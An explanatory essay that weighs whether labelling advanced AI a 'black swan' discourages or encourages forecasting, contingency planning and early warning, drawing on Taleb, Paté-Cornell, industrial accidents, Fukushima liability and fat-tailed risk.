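# Whether calling advanced AI a black swan undermines preparation for it

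## What a black swan is, and whether advanced AI fits the definition

A black swan is an event that lies outside an observer's expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explicable only afterwards. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, popularised the term in a 2007 book, and it spread from finance into government and business planning. Some writers now use it of advanced AI, meaning AI able to change the economy or society on the scale of an industrial revolution, or to cause a catastrophe. (Much of the literature speaks instead of transformative AI, or of artificial general intelligence, AGI.)

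People disagree about what follows from calling advanced AI a black swan. Critics fear that institutions will use the label as an excuse not to forecast the event, plan for it or watch for signs of it, on the grounds that nobody can foresee it. Others, including Stephen McAleese and the legal scholar Noam Kolt, use the label to argue for preparation that doesn't depend on prediction. A third group rejects the label and treats AI as a measurable trend. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "black swan" means, so the term needs to be defined first.

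### Taleb's three conditions

The term "black swan" comes from Europeans' mistaken belief that all swans were white, based on having only ever seen white ones. According to *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (Santoli and Siebenbrunner, 2018), the Dutch skipper Antony Caen reported black swans in Australia in 1636, but people at home doubted the story until Willem de Vlamingh brought back specimens more than sixty years later.

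In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) sets three conditions for a black swan. The event is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb's examples include the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet, so a black swan can be welcome as well as disastrous. A footnote in the revised prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, adds that the failure of an event everyone expects to happen is also a black swan.

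Taleb sums up the first condition as "rarity", a slightly unfortunate word. The Federal Reserve working paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) points out that nobody can call an event rare without some idea of how often it occurs, and an event with a known frequency is already within expectation.

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), people feed the bird for 1,000 days, and every feeding adds to its statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. That evidence is strongest on the evening before day 1,001, when the turkey is killed. Better statistics would not have saved it. Taleb reckons that an observer needs perhaps 3,000 days of records to estimate the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens once in 5,000 days. The rarer the event, the more an estimate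 depends on theory, because there is too little data.

The killing surprised the turkey because of what the turkey didn't know; the butcher knew the date all along. *On the Plumage of Birds* calls the search for an "objective" black swan, one that would look the same to all observers, the most severe misreading of the idea. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

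### Grey swans, white swans, rhinos and dragon kings

Related labels include the grey swan and the white swan. A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event that people know is possible but that is widely considered unlikely. *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* (Kutler, 2021) quotes a passage in which Taleb ties the term to extreme events that a model can capture. A white swan is an event that people had reason to expect, even if they could not predict when it would happen. *Computer-Suported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (2015) reproduces Taleb's example of a bridge too weak for the heavy trucks that an observer in a helicopter can already see on the road.

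The term "grey rhino" comes from a 2016 book by the strategist Michele Wucker and means a probable, visible, high-impact threat that people neglect. In Kutler's article, Wucker complains that she has lost count of the crises that people called black swans despite plentiful warnings.

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that some extreme events, which he calls dragon kings, come from a different mechanism than smaller events of the same kind. The mechanism is often a feedback that amplifies itself, and he argues that these events therefore give signs beforehand. This differs from the usual view of systems with a fat tail, where a few extreme events account for most of the total effect. On that view, a great earthquake is a small earthquake that did not stop, so nothing marks it out in advance. A market that falls 10% on each of three successive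 days illustrates a dragon king. A fall of that size happens on about one trading day in a thousand, so if the days were independent, three in a row would come once in roughly four million years. Crashes that large have happened several times in recent decades, because in a crash each loss helps cause the next. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports advance warnings of the 2006 peak in US real estate and of major corrections in Chinese shares. How much weight these successes deserve depends on how many false alarms came with them.

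Barth and Schreft classify events by what people knew beforehand. White swans are known knowns, events whose probability analysts can estimate; grey swans are known unknowns, possible events without a known probability; and black swans are unknown unknowns, events that nobody had conceived of as possible. Different writers have put the COVID-19 pandemic in all three classes. The known and unknown categories echo a 2002 press briefing by the US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, which Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) discuss alongside Taleb's definition. Machine-learning papers such as *Position* (2025) use "black swan" in a different sense, for a severe failure of a single system whose internal model departs from the real world.

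### What preparing means, and what is uncertain

Preparation covers three activities that people often confuse. Forecasting estimates what will happen and when, as when a survey asks researchers for the year in which AI could do most office work. Contingency planning settles in advance what to do if something happens. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has argued for a similar exercise, working through hypothetical shocks to the financial system. One of these shocks, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Touts Benefits of Scenario Analysis to Strengthen Financial Stability*, is the economic fallout if AI disappoints. Early warning means watching for signs that an event is near, as a laboratory does when it tests every new model for the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen. Each activity can fail while the others work, so the laboratory's test may still catch a dangerous model even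 if the survey misses the date by decades.

"Unpredictable" also has more than one meaning. Someone who calls AI unpredictable may mean that no one can predict when a capability will arrive. This is the mildest kind of unpredictability, and it does not make AI a black swan, since the observer in the helicopter does not know exactly when the bridge will fall either.

A speaker may instead mean that the surprise lies in which capabilities appear. Developers decide how much data and computing power go into a model, then test it to find out what it can do. People can expect stronger systems in general and still be surprised by the order in which particular skills appear, or by a skill that nobody thought to test for.

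The case for real ignorance is strongest when the uncertainty is about which harms will follow. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a proposal for analysing the risks of frontier AI, argues that many potential harms have neither occurred nor "been meaningfully imagined", that analysts cannot list all the relevant events, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning without a complete list. It recommends constructing hypothetical disasters systematically, so presumably people could imagine some of these harms if they tried.

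### Testing AI against the definition

Advanced AI meets the extreme-impact condition by definition. Most sceptics accept that it would matter but doubt that it will come, or that it will come soon.

Advanced AI fits the outlier condition poorly, because experts have already warned publicly that it could be catastrophic. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) collects some of these warnings. In 2023, more than 350 AI experts and public figures signed an open letter from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of 738 AI experts, the median respondent put a 5% probability on the long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Anthropic, a company that builds such systems, has warned that the results of rapid progress could be catastrophic. The 5% estimate may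 be badly wrong, but it is a published probability for a named event, so nobody who has read it can later claim that the possibility lay outside all expectation.

Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, discussed the bank Société Générale's quarterly chart of "black swan" risks and made the general point that acknowledging an event as possible disqualifies it as a black swan. Taken strictly, this means that nobody can name a future event that is a black swan to them. An event under discussion needs another name, which depends on what the observer believes. An AI catastrophe is a grey swan to someone who thinks it possible but improbable. Advanced AI is a white swan to someone who regards it as a matter of time, and a grey rhino if that person also thinks that governments are ignoring a probable danger.

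The hindsight condition cannot be tested yet. But explanations of how AI might transform or wreck an economy are already in print, so if AI does either, at least some explanations will predate the event.

The simplest way to resist this conclusion uses Taleb's own point that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. He counts three types: events unknown to everybody, events that others know about but the observer does not, and events that the observer knows about but judges too improbable to take seriously. On this definition, advanced AI could well be a black swan for a ministry that has never read the warnings, or has read and dismissed them. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives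 on risk and the unforeseen*, reply that this wide definition is counterproductive in risk management and that the term should cover only unknown unknowns.

Aven's version seems the better reading of Taleb, since September 11 was a case of some people knowing and others not, but Haugen and Vinnem's is safer advice for a ministry. Aven agrees that the three types call for different measures. A ministry can fix its ignorance of what other people know by asking them, and it can revisit an estimate that dismissed a risk, but neither measure works on something that nobody has thought of. An official who says "black swan" without saying which type therefore hasn't indicated which measures would help.

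Barth and Schreft argue that an event somebody had contemplated can still be a black swan if people so misunderstood its meaning that its arrival overturns the common view of what is possible. They class the atomic bombing of Japan this way, although the people who built the bomb had contemplated it. Advanced AI might qualify on the same terms, but most technologies that changed the world probably would too, and Taleb does say that almost no technologies of note came from design and planning. Barth and Schreft also hold that previously unknown events can only be classified in their aftermath, so their definition gives no grounds for calling AI a black swan in advance.

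Santoli and Siebenbrunner treat a black swan as an event that an observer cannot imagine, and prove from two assumptions that such events occur. Their "Horatio principle" is that some event occurs that is so large that nobody can imagine a larger one. Their "Murphy's law" is that for every event that occurs, a larger one occurs too. Together, these assumptions imply that an event larger than the one in the Horatio principle occurs, and nobody can imagine it. The logic is sound, but Murphy's law is a strong assumption because it implies that an endless series of ever larger events occurs.

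The paper's more useful point, made in passing, is that a person can imagine *that* something unimaginable will happen without being able to say what it is. For example, someone can sensibly believe that AI will cause at least one serious harm that is on nobody's list, and still have a long list of possible harms.

### Surprise in a world that has not changed

On the standard view, black swans surprise us because the world changes unpredictably. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that they can also arise in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Their example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They note that the US government's measure of the bank's capacity to absorb losses stayed the same during that time, while investors' perception changed. Lee and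 colleagues say the collapse came without any precursor, whereas Kutler recalls that warnings, largely unheeded, preceded the wider financial crisis. If Kutler is right, that strengthens the case for misperception.

To make the idea exact, Lee and colleagues compare two versions of the same decision problem, the real one and the one that people perceive. An action taken in a given situation is a black swan of this kind if it meets two conditions:

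- The real outcome is much worse than it looks. If R is the true value of the outcome (a negative number) and u(R) the perceived value, then R − u(R) < −C for some large constant C.
- The real probability is small but above zero, while the perceived probability is exactly zero.

They then prove that distorted perception does no harm when there is only one decision to make or only two possible states of the world, because the best action in the perceived problem is also the best in the real one. With three states and two steps, the best actions can differ. They also prove that as people gather more experience, their estimates converge on the world as they perceive it, because they perceive new data with the same distortion. Under certain conditions, the gap between that world and the real one never falls below a fixed amount.

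An institution that has rounded the probability of an AI catastrophe down to zero could collect reports for years and still be surprised when a catastrophe happened, even if it was foreseeable. The event would be Aven's third type of black swan, and the remedy would be to reassess the probability.

The paper offers definitions, theorems and the example of one bankruptcy, which don't establish how often real surprises work this way. Its insurance example shows the opposite error: most people would pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of only 10, so they give that rare loss too much weight rather than too little. AI also isn't an unchanging environment. Companies keep training new models, so an observer with perfectly calibrated beliefs about last year's systems could still be surprised by this year's.

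## The case that the label excuses inaction

Critics of the label make two complaints. People who believe an event is unforeseeable stop looking for it, and people who failed to look for an event call it unforeseeable afterwards. Both complaints go back at least to 2012, when Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering at Stanford University, attacked the fashion for "black swans" and "perfect storms". (A perfect storm is a disaster in which several forces combine to do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.)

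### Paté-Cornell's charge

Paté-Cornell wrote in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012) that industry and government had used the two metaphors "as excuses to wait for an accident to happen". Her university's account of the research, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), instead describes people who use the terms after a disaster to excuse poor planning. Most of the evidence concerns excuses made after a disaster rather than the use of the terms to justify waiting for one.

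She uses the black swan to represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough and which research can reduce. The perfect storm represents aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Even a gambler who knows everything about a fair die can't say how the next throw will land. Neither kind of uncertainty justifies waiting. An institution can look for clues to what it doesn't know, and analysts can estimate how often the ingredients of a rare coincidence will occur together, because people have usually observed those ingredients before.

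The standard axioms of rational choice, associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, merge the two kinds of uncertainty into one probability. A 1% risk estimated from decades of records then counts the same as a 1% risk that somebody guessed. Paté-Cornell points out that a decision-maker may also be averse to ambiguity, and would then pay more to reduce the guessed risk. For that person, ignorance about a hazard is a reason to spend more on it rather than an excuse for inaction.

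Paté-Cornell reserves the term "black swan" for events that people could not imagine because they had known nothing like them. She counts the AIDS virus as one of very few. She excludes new influenza viruses, because health services can monitor the early signs. She also excludes the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. She says the plant's designers ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had caused similar waves. She also thinks analysts could have anticipated the 2008 financial crisis better if they had built its warning signs into their models.

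Where statistics are thin, she recommends that analysts list the system's components, work out how each could fail, and look hard for failures that depend on one another or on something outside the system. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of losing outside power, and its backup generators fail in 1% of those cases. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 10,000 years on average. But if a flood that comes once in 500 years disables both supplies, a total loss is at least twenty times as likely. Analysts can discover this by mapping what the water would reach, even if they have no record of total power losses.

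Paté-Cornell has also applied risk analysis to people, and suggested retraining and recertifying anaesthetists based on her study of anaesthesia accidents. She has also estimated the probability that an insurance company will fail, given its age and size. Her wider programme includes monitoring near misses, reinforcing the system, preparing a response and checking whether an organisation's incentives reward risk-taking. None of this predicts when a failure will happen, and she doesn't claim that it does. She describes risk analysis as "just giving the probability of various scenarios".

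It is uncertain how far the method applies to advanced AI. It works best when analysts understand a system's components, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. The method should apply more easily to a model's surroundings, such as who has access to it, what it can control and whether anyone can switch it off.

### Grey rhinos and the accident counts

Michele Wucker, who coined the term "grey rhino", said in *Move Over, Black Swan* (2016) that the black swan idea had been important as a warning to look out for what people were missing. But she objected that people spot black swans only in hindsight, and use them as "cop-outs" when bad things happen.

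Wucker's argument rests on two debt crises. In 2001, as a financial journalist, she wrote about a proposal for Argentina's creditors to write off about 30% of its debt. Bankers told her that everybody thought this was necessary but that they would lose their jobs if they said so publicly. Argentina defaulted, and the creditors lost more than 70%. A decade later, traders and bankers discussed Greece's debts openly, and in early 2012 private creditors agreed to a restructuring at the last minute. Wucker concludes that what matters is whether decision-makers will face a threat they can already see. She adds that acting early costs less and works better, but that people are least likely to act then.

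The comparison supports her view that people neglect obvious dangers, but it is little evidence about the label's effect. By her own account, the Argentine bankers knew what was coming and kept quiet to protect their jobs and bonuses. Her argument applies to AI only if a dangerous outcome is probable as well as visible, which is disputed.

The accident record seems to offer stronger evidence. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reviewed 50 major accidents in the process industries, such as chemicals, over 25 years and found that none was a black swan. Some managers and speakers in the industry had called them that, as if to say "how could we have known?" In every case the company had either neglected safeguards it knew it needed, or ignored requirements to analyse start-up, shutdown or maintenance and so lacked barriers for those operations. This is the consultancy's own count,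 and a business that advises on safety has some interest in finding accidents preventable. It acknowledges having seen a few real black swans, which involved unexplained chemistry, and estimates that they make up under 1% of major accidents.

In *Thinking the unthinkable*, a study of industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards, Krausmann and Necci (2021) say they never encountered such an accident that qualified as a black swan. They also cite Baybutt's review of 68 incidents, all of which involved some lapse in established safety practice.

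These verdicts are less decisive than they sound. Krausmann and Necci reserve the term for events unknown to science, the narrowest of Aven's three types, so very few accidents could have qualified. All the reviewers also knew how each accident had ended, and Taleb's third condition for a black swan is that people find it explicable afterwards. A count of accidents also leaves out the plants that lacked the same safeguards but never exploded.

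Warnings written down beforehand are better evidence. Krausmann and Necci describe a chemical plant in Texas that flooded during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The water cut the power to its refrigeration, chemicals that had to stay cold caught fire, and 21 people went to hospital. The plant stood in a designated flood zone and its insurer had warned the company of the danger, but the company had not treated flooding of its power and cooling systems as a credible risk. When prosecutors brought charges, the company called the fire an act of God.

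### Four steps from the label to harm

Together, these arguments suggest four ways in which calling something a black swan could undermine preparation:

1. Nobody can give a date, so there is no point in forecasting.
2. Nobody can name the scenario, so there is nothing to plan for.
3. Nothing will announce the event, so there is nothing to watch for.
4. Nobody could have known, so nobody is answerable.

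The first three are inferences, and each can fail. The last is an incentive, which can influence even people who see through the inferences.

Some forecasters blame the label for discouraging their work. Guntram Werther, in *When Black Swans Aren't*, argues that the strong version of Taleb's view, on which meaningful forecasting is impossible, has put "unreal limits" on efforts to improve professional practice. A forecast doesn't have to say when an event will happen. Engineers call a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year a hundred-year flood. If the years are independent, a factory that operates for 30 years has a 26% chance of at least one such flood (1 − 0.99³⁰). Such figures can mislead. In 2002 a flood rose 1.3 metres above the hundred-year level at a Czech chemical plant and released more than 80 tonnes of chlorine. Krausmann and Necci report that historical records showed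 similar floods in the area, so the plant's forecast failed because it left out existing data.

In practice, safety teams do move from "no known scenario" to "no plan". According to an editorial in the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the safety consultant John Murphy has observed that even when members of a hazard-study team can imagine an accident, they often dismiss it as "not credible" if they can't name a company that has suffered it. Many firms also drop any scenario whose probability falls below a set threshold, and official risk registers similarly leave out some risks that lack a likelihood estimate.

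Still, planners can start from what would be lost, whatever the cause. Krausmann and Necci cite advice that a plant's emergency plan should assume that safety barriers have failed, key staff are absent and no outside help is coming. Such a plan would help in a flood, an earthquake or an event nobody has thought of. The AIChE editorial similarly recommends that companies prepare and practise emergency procedures that cover a wide range of contingencies. Planners can't write a detailed script for an unknown scenario, but they can still provide spare generators and hold evacuation drills.

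Krausmann and Necci think it reasonable to assume that even true black swans have precursors. They draw on the sociologist Barry Turner's theory that disasters "incubate" as small failures pile up, people get used to them, and the system drifts towards collapse. Their assumption is based on accidents whose precursors investigators went looking for afterwards. Monitoring also produces false alarms, so somebody has to rank the signals. Krausmann and Necci suggest ranking them by credibility, by the time left to act and by how bad the event would be.

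The argument that warning systems can't work without precursors has some force for AI. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, uses "black swan" for a rare but catastrophic failure that testing may miss because a system meets far more inputs in use than in evaluation. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand. *Safety Cases* nonetheless proposes a precaution, which is to arrange AI systems so that many would have to misbehave together before the result was unacceptable. Copies of one model could share a flaw, however, just as one flood can disable both of a plant's power supplies. Early warning may not work for some AI failures, but contingency planning and safer design are still possible.

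### Who answers for the unforeseeable

The Fukushima accident shows how calling a disaster unforeseeable can serve as an excuse for failing to prepare. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), blamed the tsunami, but a parliamentary commission concluded in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) that the direct causes "were all foreseeable". TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, yet TEPCO took no protective steps. The company had also failed to carry out required earthquake reinforcements on the three reactors that later melted down, which gave it a motive to blame the tsunami rather than the earthquake. According to UPI (2012), the commission called putting all the blame on the "unexpected" tsunami "an attempt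 to avoid responsibility".

The courts have been more lenient with the executives. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion, for neglecting expert warnings. Newsday (2025) reports that in March 2025 Japan's top court cleared two former executives of criminal negligence, ruling that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable. In June the Tokyo High Court reversed the 2022 order. The civil case depended largely on a government earthquake assessment from 2002. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, the assessment predicted a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, and the actual wave was up to 15 metres high. The High Court held that the assessment had not been urgent enough to require immediate measures. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that by this reasoning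 nobody could ever be liable, since nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* notes that the civil case then went to the Supreme Court.

If executives expect to escape blame for a disaster by calling it unforeseeable, they have less reason to pay for precautions and some reason to avoid learning about the risks. Krausmann and Necci suggest that some plant operators avoid analysing natural hazards because the results might force them to make expensive alterations. The law already allows this defence in some cases. International guidance that makes polluters pay for damage, for instance, exempts an operator after a serious natural disaster that it could not reasonably have foreseen.

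Organizations can neglect known dangers without calling them black swans, and the label at most makes a familiar excuse sound respectable. TEPCO and its regulators knew of the danger in 2006, the year before Taleb's book appeared, so the label cannot have caused the original neglect. Financial incentives explain much of the neglect elsewhere. Krausmann and Necci report that before the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery, financial performance determined 70% of executives' bonuses and safety targets 15%.

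The black swan label may still be useful, particularly to an industry trying to contain the damage from one member's accident. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, Exxon's chief executive reportedly accused BP of doing other oil companies a great disservice by suggesting that the disaster was no black swan and had implications for the whole industry. If the spill was a freak event, regulators had less reason to inspect other companies' wells. After a serious failure at one AI company, the others would face the same temptation to call it a black swan.

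### Labels applied before the event

The main weakness of the charge, when applied to AI, is that writers on AI mostly use the label before any disaster, often as a warning. In Paté-Cornell's cases, the industrial reviews and the Fukushima trials, people used it to excuse themselves after a disaster had happened. *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) calls catastrophic failures inevitable in complex AI systems and treats this as a reason to prepare for them. Lee and colleagues hope their definitions will help people write algorithms that prevent black swans by correcting errors of perception. Stuff's *Could a grey swan event bring down AI* (2025) uses the milder label to warn of how much the world economy has come to depend on AI.

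In the first months of COVID-19, people used the label both to urge preparation and to excuse inaction. On March 6, 2020, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital told the heads of its companies that the coronavirus was "the black swan of 2020" and urged them to brace for economic shocks. Red Team Analysis Society's *Why the COVID-19 is not a black swan event* (2020) quotes the note but rejects the label as untrue. Miriam Meckel later complained in *Forget the Black Swan* that many leaders were using the label to excuse themselves from thorough thinking. Arguably, Sequoia misapplied the term but was right to tell companies to prepare.

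Taleb denied that the pandemic was a black swan. *"Black Swan" an excuse for inaction* (2020) quotes a note from that January in which he urged policymakers to act swiftly and rejected the belief "that nothing can be done". His position gives no support to people who use his term to justify passivity.

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, argue in *The curse of the Black Swan* (2016) that a surprising disaster can lead to an extreme response rather than inaction. They compare the attacks of September 11, 2001 with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada's loss was almost the same as America's in 2001. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, while the United States invaded Afghanistan and later Iraq. Mueller and Stewart say that once people adopt an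 extreme response, it is very hard to get them to reconsider. They also say people wrongly treat a freak event as a sign of more to come.

Companies also changed after the 2001 attacks. In the World Economic Forum's *Betting on disaster* (2018), the risk researcher Howard Kunreuther says that firms had put very little emphasis on low-probability events before the attacks and have given them more attention since. This is evidence of how people react to shocking events, and the label's effect is hard to separate out. But it does count against any simple rule that people who think a disaster was unforeseeable will do nothing. Overreaction isn't good preparation either, because a country can spend heavily on preventing a repeat of the last attack and neglect other risks.

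Critics can reply that applying the label in advance gives a company an excuse to use later. A company that says for years that AI may fail in ways nobody can foresee will have its defence ready when a system does fail. Krausmann and Necci similarly think that loose definitions of the term encourage fatalism about accidents and make litigation harder.

The reply is plausible, but a published warning also counts against whoever published it, because it shows that they had considered the possibility. Institutional Investor's *Stop Calling the Pandemic a 'Black Swan'* applies the same test to fund managers, saying that nobody can blame them for failing to foresee the virus, only for not considering that something like it might happen.

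A specific warning commits its author to more than a vague one does. Someone who warns only that "something terrible and unforeseeable may happen" commits to nothing, and could later use the warning as an excuse. That is much harder for someone who has named a particular failure and stated what they will do about it. Even a specific warning may not be enough to win in court. TEPCO's shareholders could cite a predicted wave height, and they still lost in the High Court.

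Clear examples of officials, executives or investors citing AI's unpredictability as a reason not to plan are hard to find. Recent reports suggest that AI companies are planning. Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026) relays an October report by the news site Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through such scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also describes contingency plans. But a plan for surviving public anger protects the company and may do nothing to prevent the catastrophe or limit the harm to anyone else.

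The shortage of examples is only weak evidence against the critics. Institutions that decide not to plan rarely publish their reasons, and there has not yet been an AI disaster on the scale the critics fear, so nobody has had reason to claim that one was unforeseeable.

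## The case that the label encourages preparation without prediction

Taleb advises people to build resilience to black swans instead of trying to predict them. Several writers on AI similarly accept that nobody can say when advanced AI will arrive or exactly what it will do, and they treat this as a reason to start preparing. The mathematics behind Taleb's advice concerns the size of disasters, but writers on AI often apply his reasoning to the date of an invention, where the mathematics supports it much less.

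### Properties without predictions

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong. In their view, predicting a pandemic's deaths with a single number, without a range, is bad science even if the number turns out to be right, because one number can't describe a quantity that depends on a few extreme cases. They complain that readers of *The Black Swan* miss its central point, that some events have "stable and well-known properties" and still can't be predicted one by one.

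The property they rely on most is the tail exponent, α, which measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. In the simplest fat-tailed distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, the probability that an event is at least as large as x is:

P(X ≥ x) = 1/x^α, for x ≥ 1

If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times rarer, so larger events add less and less to the average, which is finite. If α is 1, events ten times as large are only ten times rarer. Events of size 10 to 100 then add as much to the average as events of size 1 to 10, as do events of size 100 to 1,000, and so on without end. The total is infinite, so the distribution has no finite mean to forecast. If α is below 1, each of these ranges adds more than the one before.

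Forecasting is difficult even when the mean exists. Taleb and colleagues suggest treating any variable with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, because averages of past records stabilize too slowly. An exponent of about 1.13 gives the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total. With that exponent, an analyst would need 100 trillion observations to estimate the mean as reliably as with 30 observations from a bell curve.

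Cirillo and Taleb had already estimated the exponent for 72 pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, and found it was below 1. This property is stable in the sense that random selections of 30 of those pandemics gave similar values. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll must be finite. But the few worst pandemics largely determine that mean, and 72 events are too few to estimate it reliably.

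A milder example shows how a forecaster can have a good record and still mislead people. Taleb and colleagues plot a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve. In their example, 85% of observations fall below the mean, and half fall below 13% of it. Suppose that deaths from outbreaks of a disease follow this distribution, with an average of 1,000 per outbreak. Half of the outbreaks will kill fewer than 130 people, and an official who always predicts fewer than 1,000 deaths will be right about 85% of the time. A health service that relied on these predictions would be overwhelmed by the rare outbreak that killed 20,000.

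Small errors in estimating growth can produce fat tails. Cases that double every three days grow about a million-fold in 60 days, compared with about 33,000-fold if they double every four days. Here, a one-day error in the doubling time makes the forecast total wrong by a factor of 32.

Ioannidis wanted better evidence before governments took drastic action. Taleb and colleagues call this the "delay fallacy", the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's term for reasoning that we should decide nothing now because we will know more if we wait. Most new observations are of ordinary cases, which reveal little about the extremes, and by the time an extreme case appears it is often too late to act. Taleb and colleagues conclude that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. In their example, an airline passenger who doubts the pilot's skills should get off while that is still possible.

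The example is persuasive partly because getting off a plane is only a minor inconvenience. When a precaution is expensive and hard to reverse, waiting to learn more can be sensible. Taleb and his co-authors answer that early measures against a contagious disease are far cheaper than late ones and allow time to study the disease. This is plausible for quarantining travellers, but it has to be argued separately for each precaution.

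### Which risks qualify

Taleb and his colleagues restrict their argument to systemic risks that multiply. Car crashes are additive because one crash doesn't normally cause others across the country, but an infected person infects other people, who infect more. Ioannidis and his colleagues had compared the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 for people under 65 with the risk of driving some distance. Taleb and his colleagues object that even if the two risks were equal for one person, only the disease could suddenly kill huge numbers of people.

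*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the fuller argument. It concerns ruin, meaning a loss with no recovery, such as extinction. A risk of ruin that may look acceptable once accumulates with repetition. A society that takes a 1 in 10,000 chance 10,000 times has a 63% probability of ruin (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The paper treats ruin as infinitely harmful, so any real probability of it outweighs any finite benefit, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Taleb and his co-authors therefore wanted severe limits on genetically modified organisms, but they were less worried about nuclear energy, whose harms they considered comparatively limited and better understood.

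The argument is weakest where it treats ruin as an infinite harm, because people can imagine some route to ruin from almost any policy, including a ban on a technology that might have prevented a different disaster. The paper responds that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. A new technology has no such record, so this response doesn't settle whether the risk from AI is large enough to count.

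The 2014 paper also offers a test that requires no probabilities. Analysts trace how harm could spread through a system and ask whether anything would contain it. The results for AI risks are mixed. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does local damage. A pathogen designed with an AI system's help could spread like any other disease, and self-copying malware could spread too. If thousands of hospitals relied on one model, a flaw in it could harm patients in all of them at once, but the damage would stop there unless other services depended on those hospitals.

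AI lacks the kind of data that Cirillo and Taleb had for pandemics. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, notes how little empirical data on AI risk exists. People often speculate that AI systems will make sudden jumps in capability and risk, but even someone who knows a system's parameters well can't automatically tell how large the resulting catastrophes could be. The model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that the expected loss from an AI catastrophe is finite, which for a Pareto distribution would mean an exponent above 1. Nobody has the data to check this. The claim that AI risk is fat-tailed therefore rests mostly on analogy. The analogy is closest for engineered pathogens, which would cause pandemics, and weaker for an AI system that escapes human control.

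### The argument from an unknown date

McAleese (2022), in *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, asks what would follow if the creation of AGI were a black swan, without insisting that it will be. He can confidently say that a reader he has never met is between one and two metres tall, because the heights of many other people are known. But an invention may happen only once, so there may be no similar data to predict it from, and even experts misjudge the timing. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away two years before he achieved it. It is also unclear which trends lead to AGI, and people may not recognise the first AGI because nobody knows what it will look like.

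McAleese concludes that a forecast such as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2040" may hide a very wide range of dates, and that the true date may fall outside even that range. He recommends preparing for both very short and very long timelines. The tail exponent does little to support this, because it describes the sizes of many events of the same kind, and the arrival of AGI is a single event with a date. McAleese's historical examples support it better, but they are selected famous mistakes and don't show how often experts get such dates right.

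He also concedes in his post that AGI is a known unknown, and one reader objected that people have long predicted AGI, though not its exact form or timing.

Another reader asked how anyone could prepare for unknown unknowns. McAleese, who applies Taleb's label to AGI, replied that Taleb's main advice, resilience, would not be effective for AGI. He didn't say why, but presumably it is because nobody recovers from extinction, one of the outcomes he considers. He said people should instead imagine a wide range of scenarios to turn unknown unknowns into known ones.

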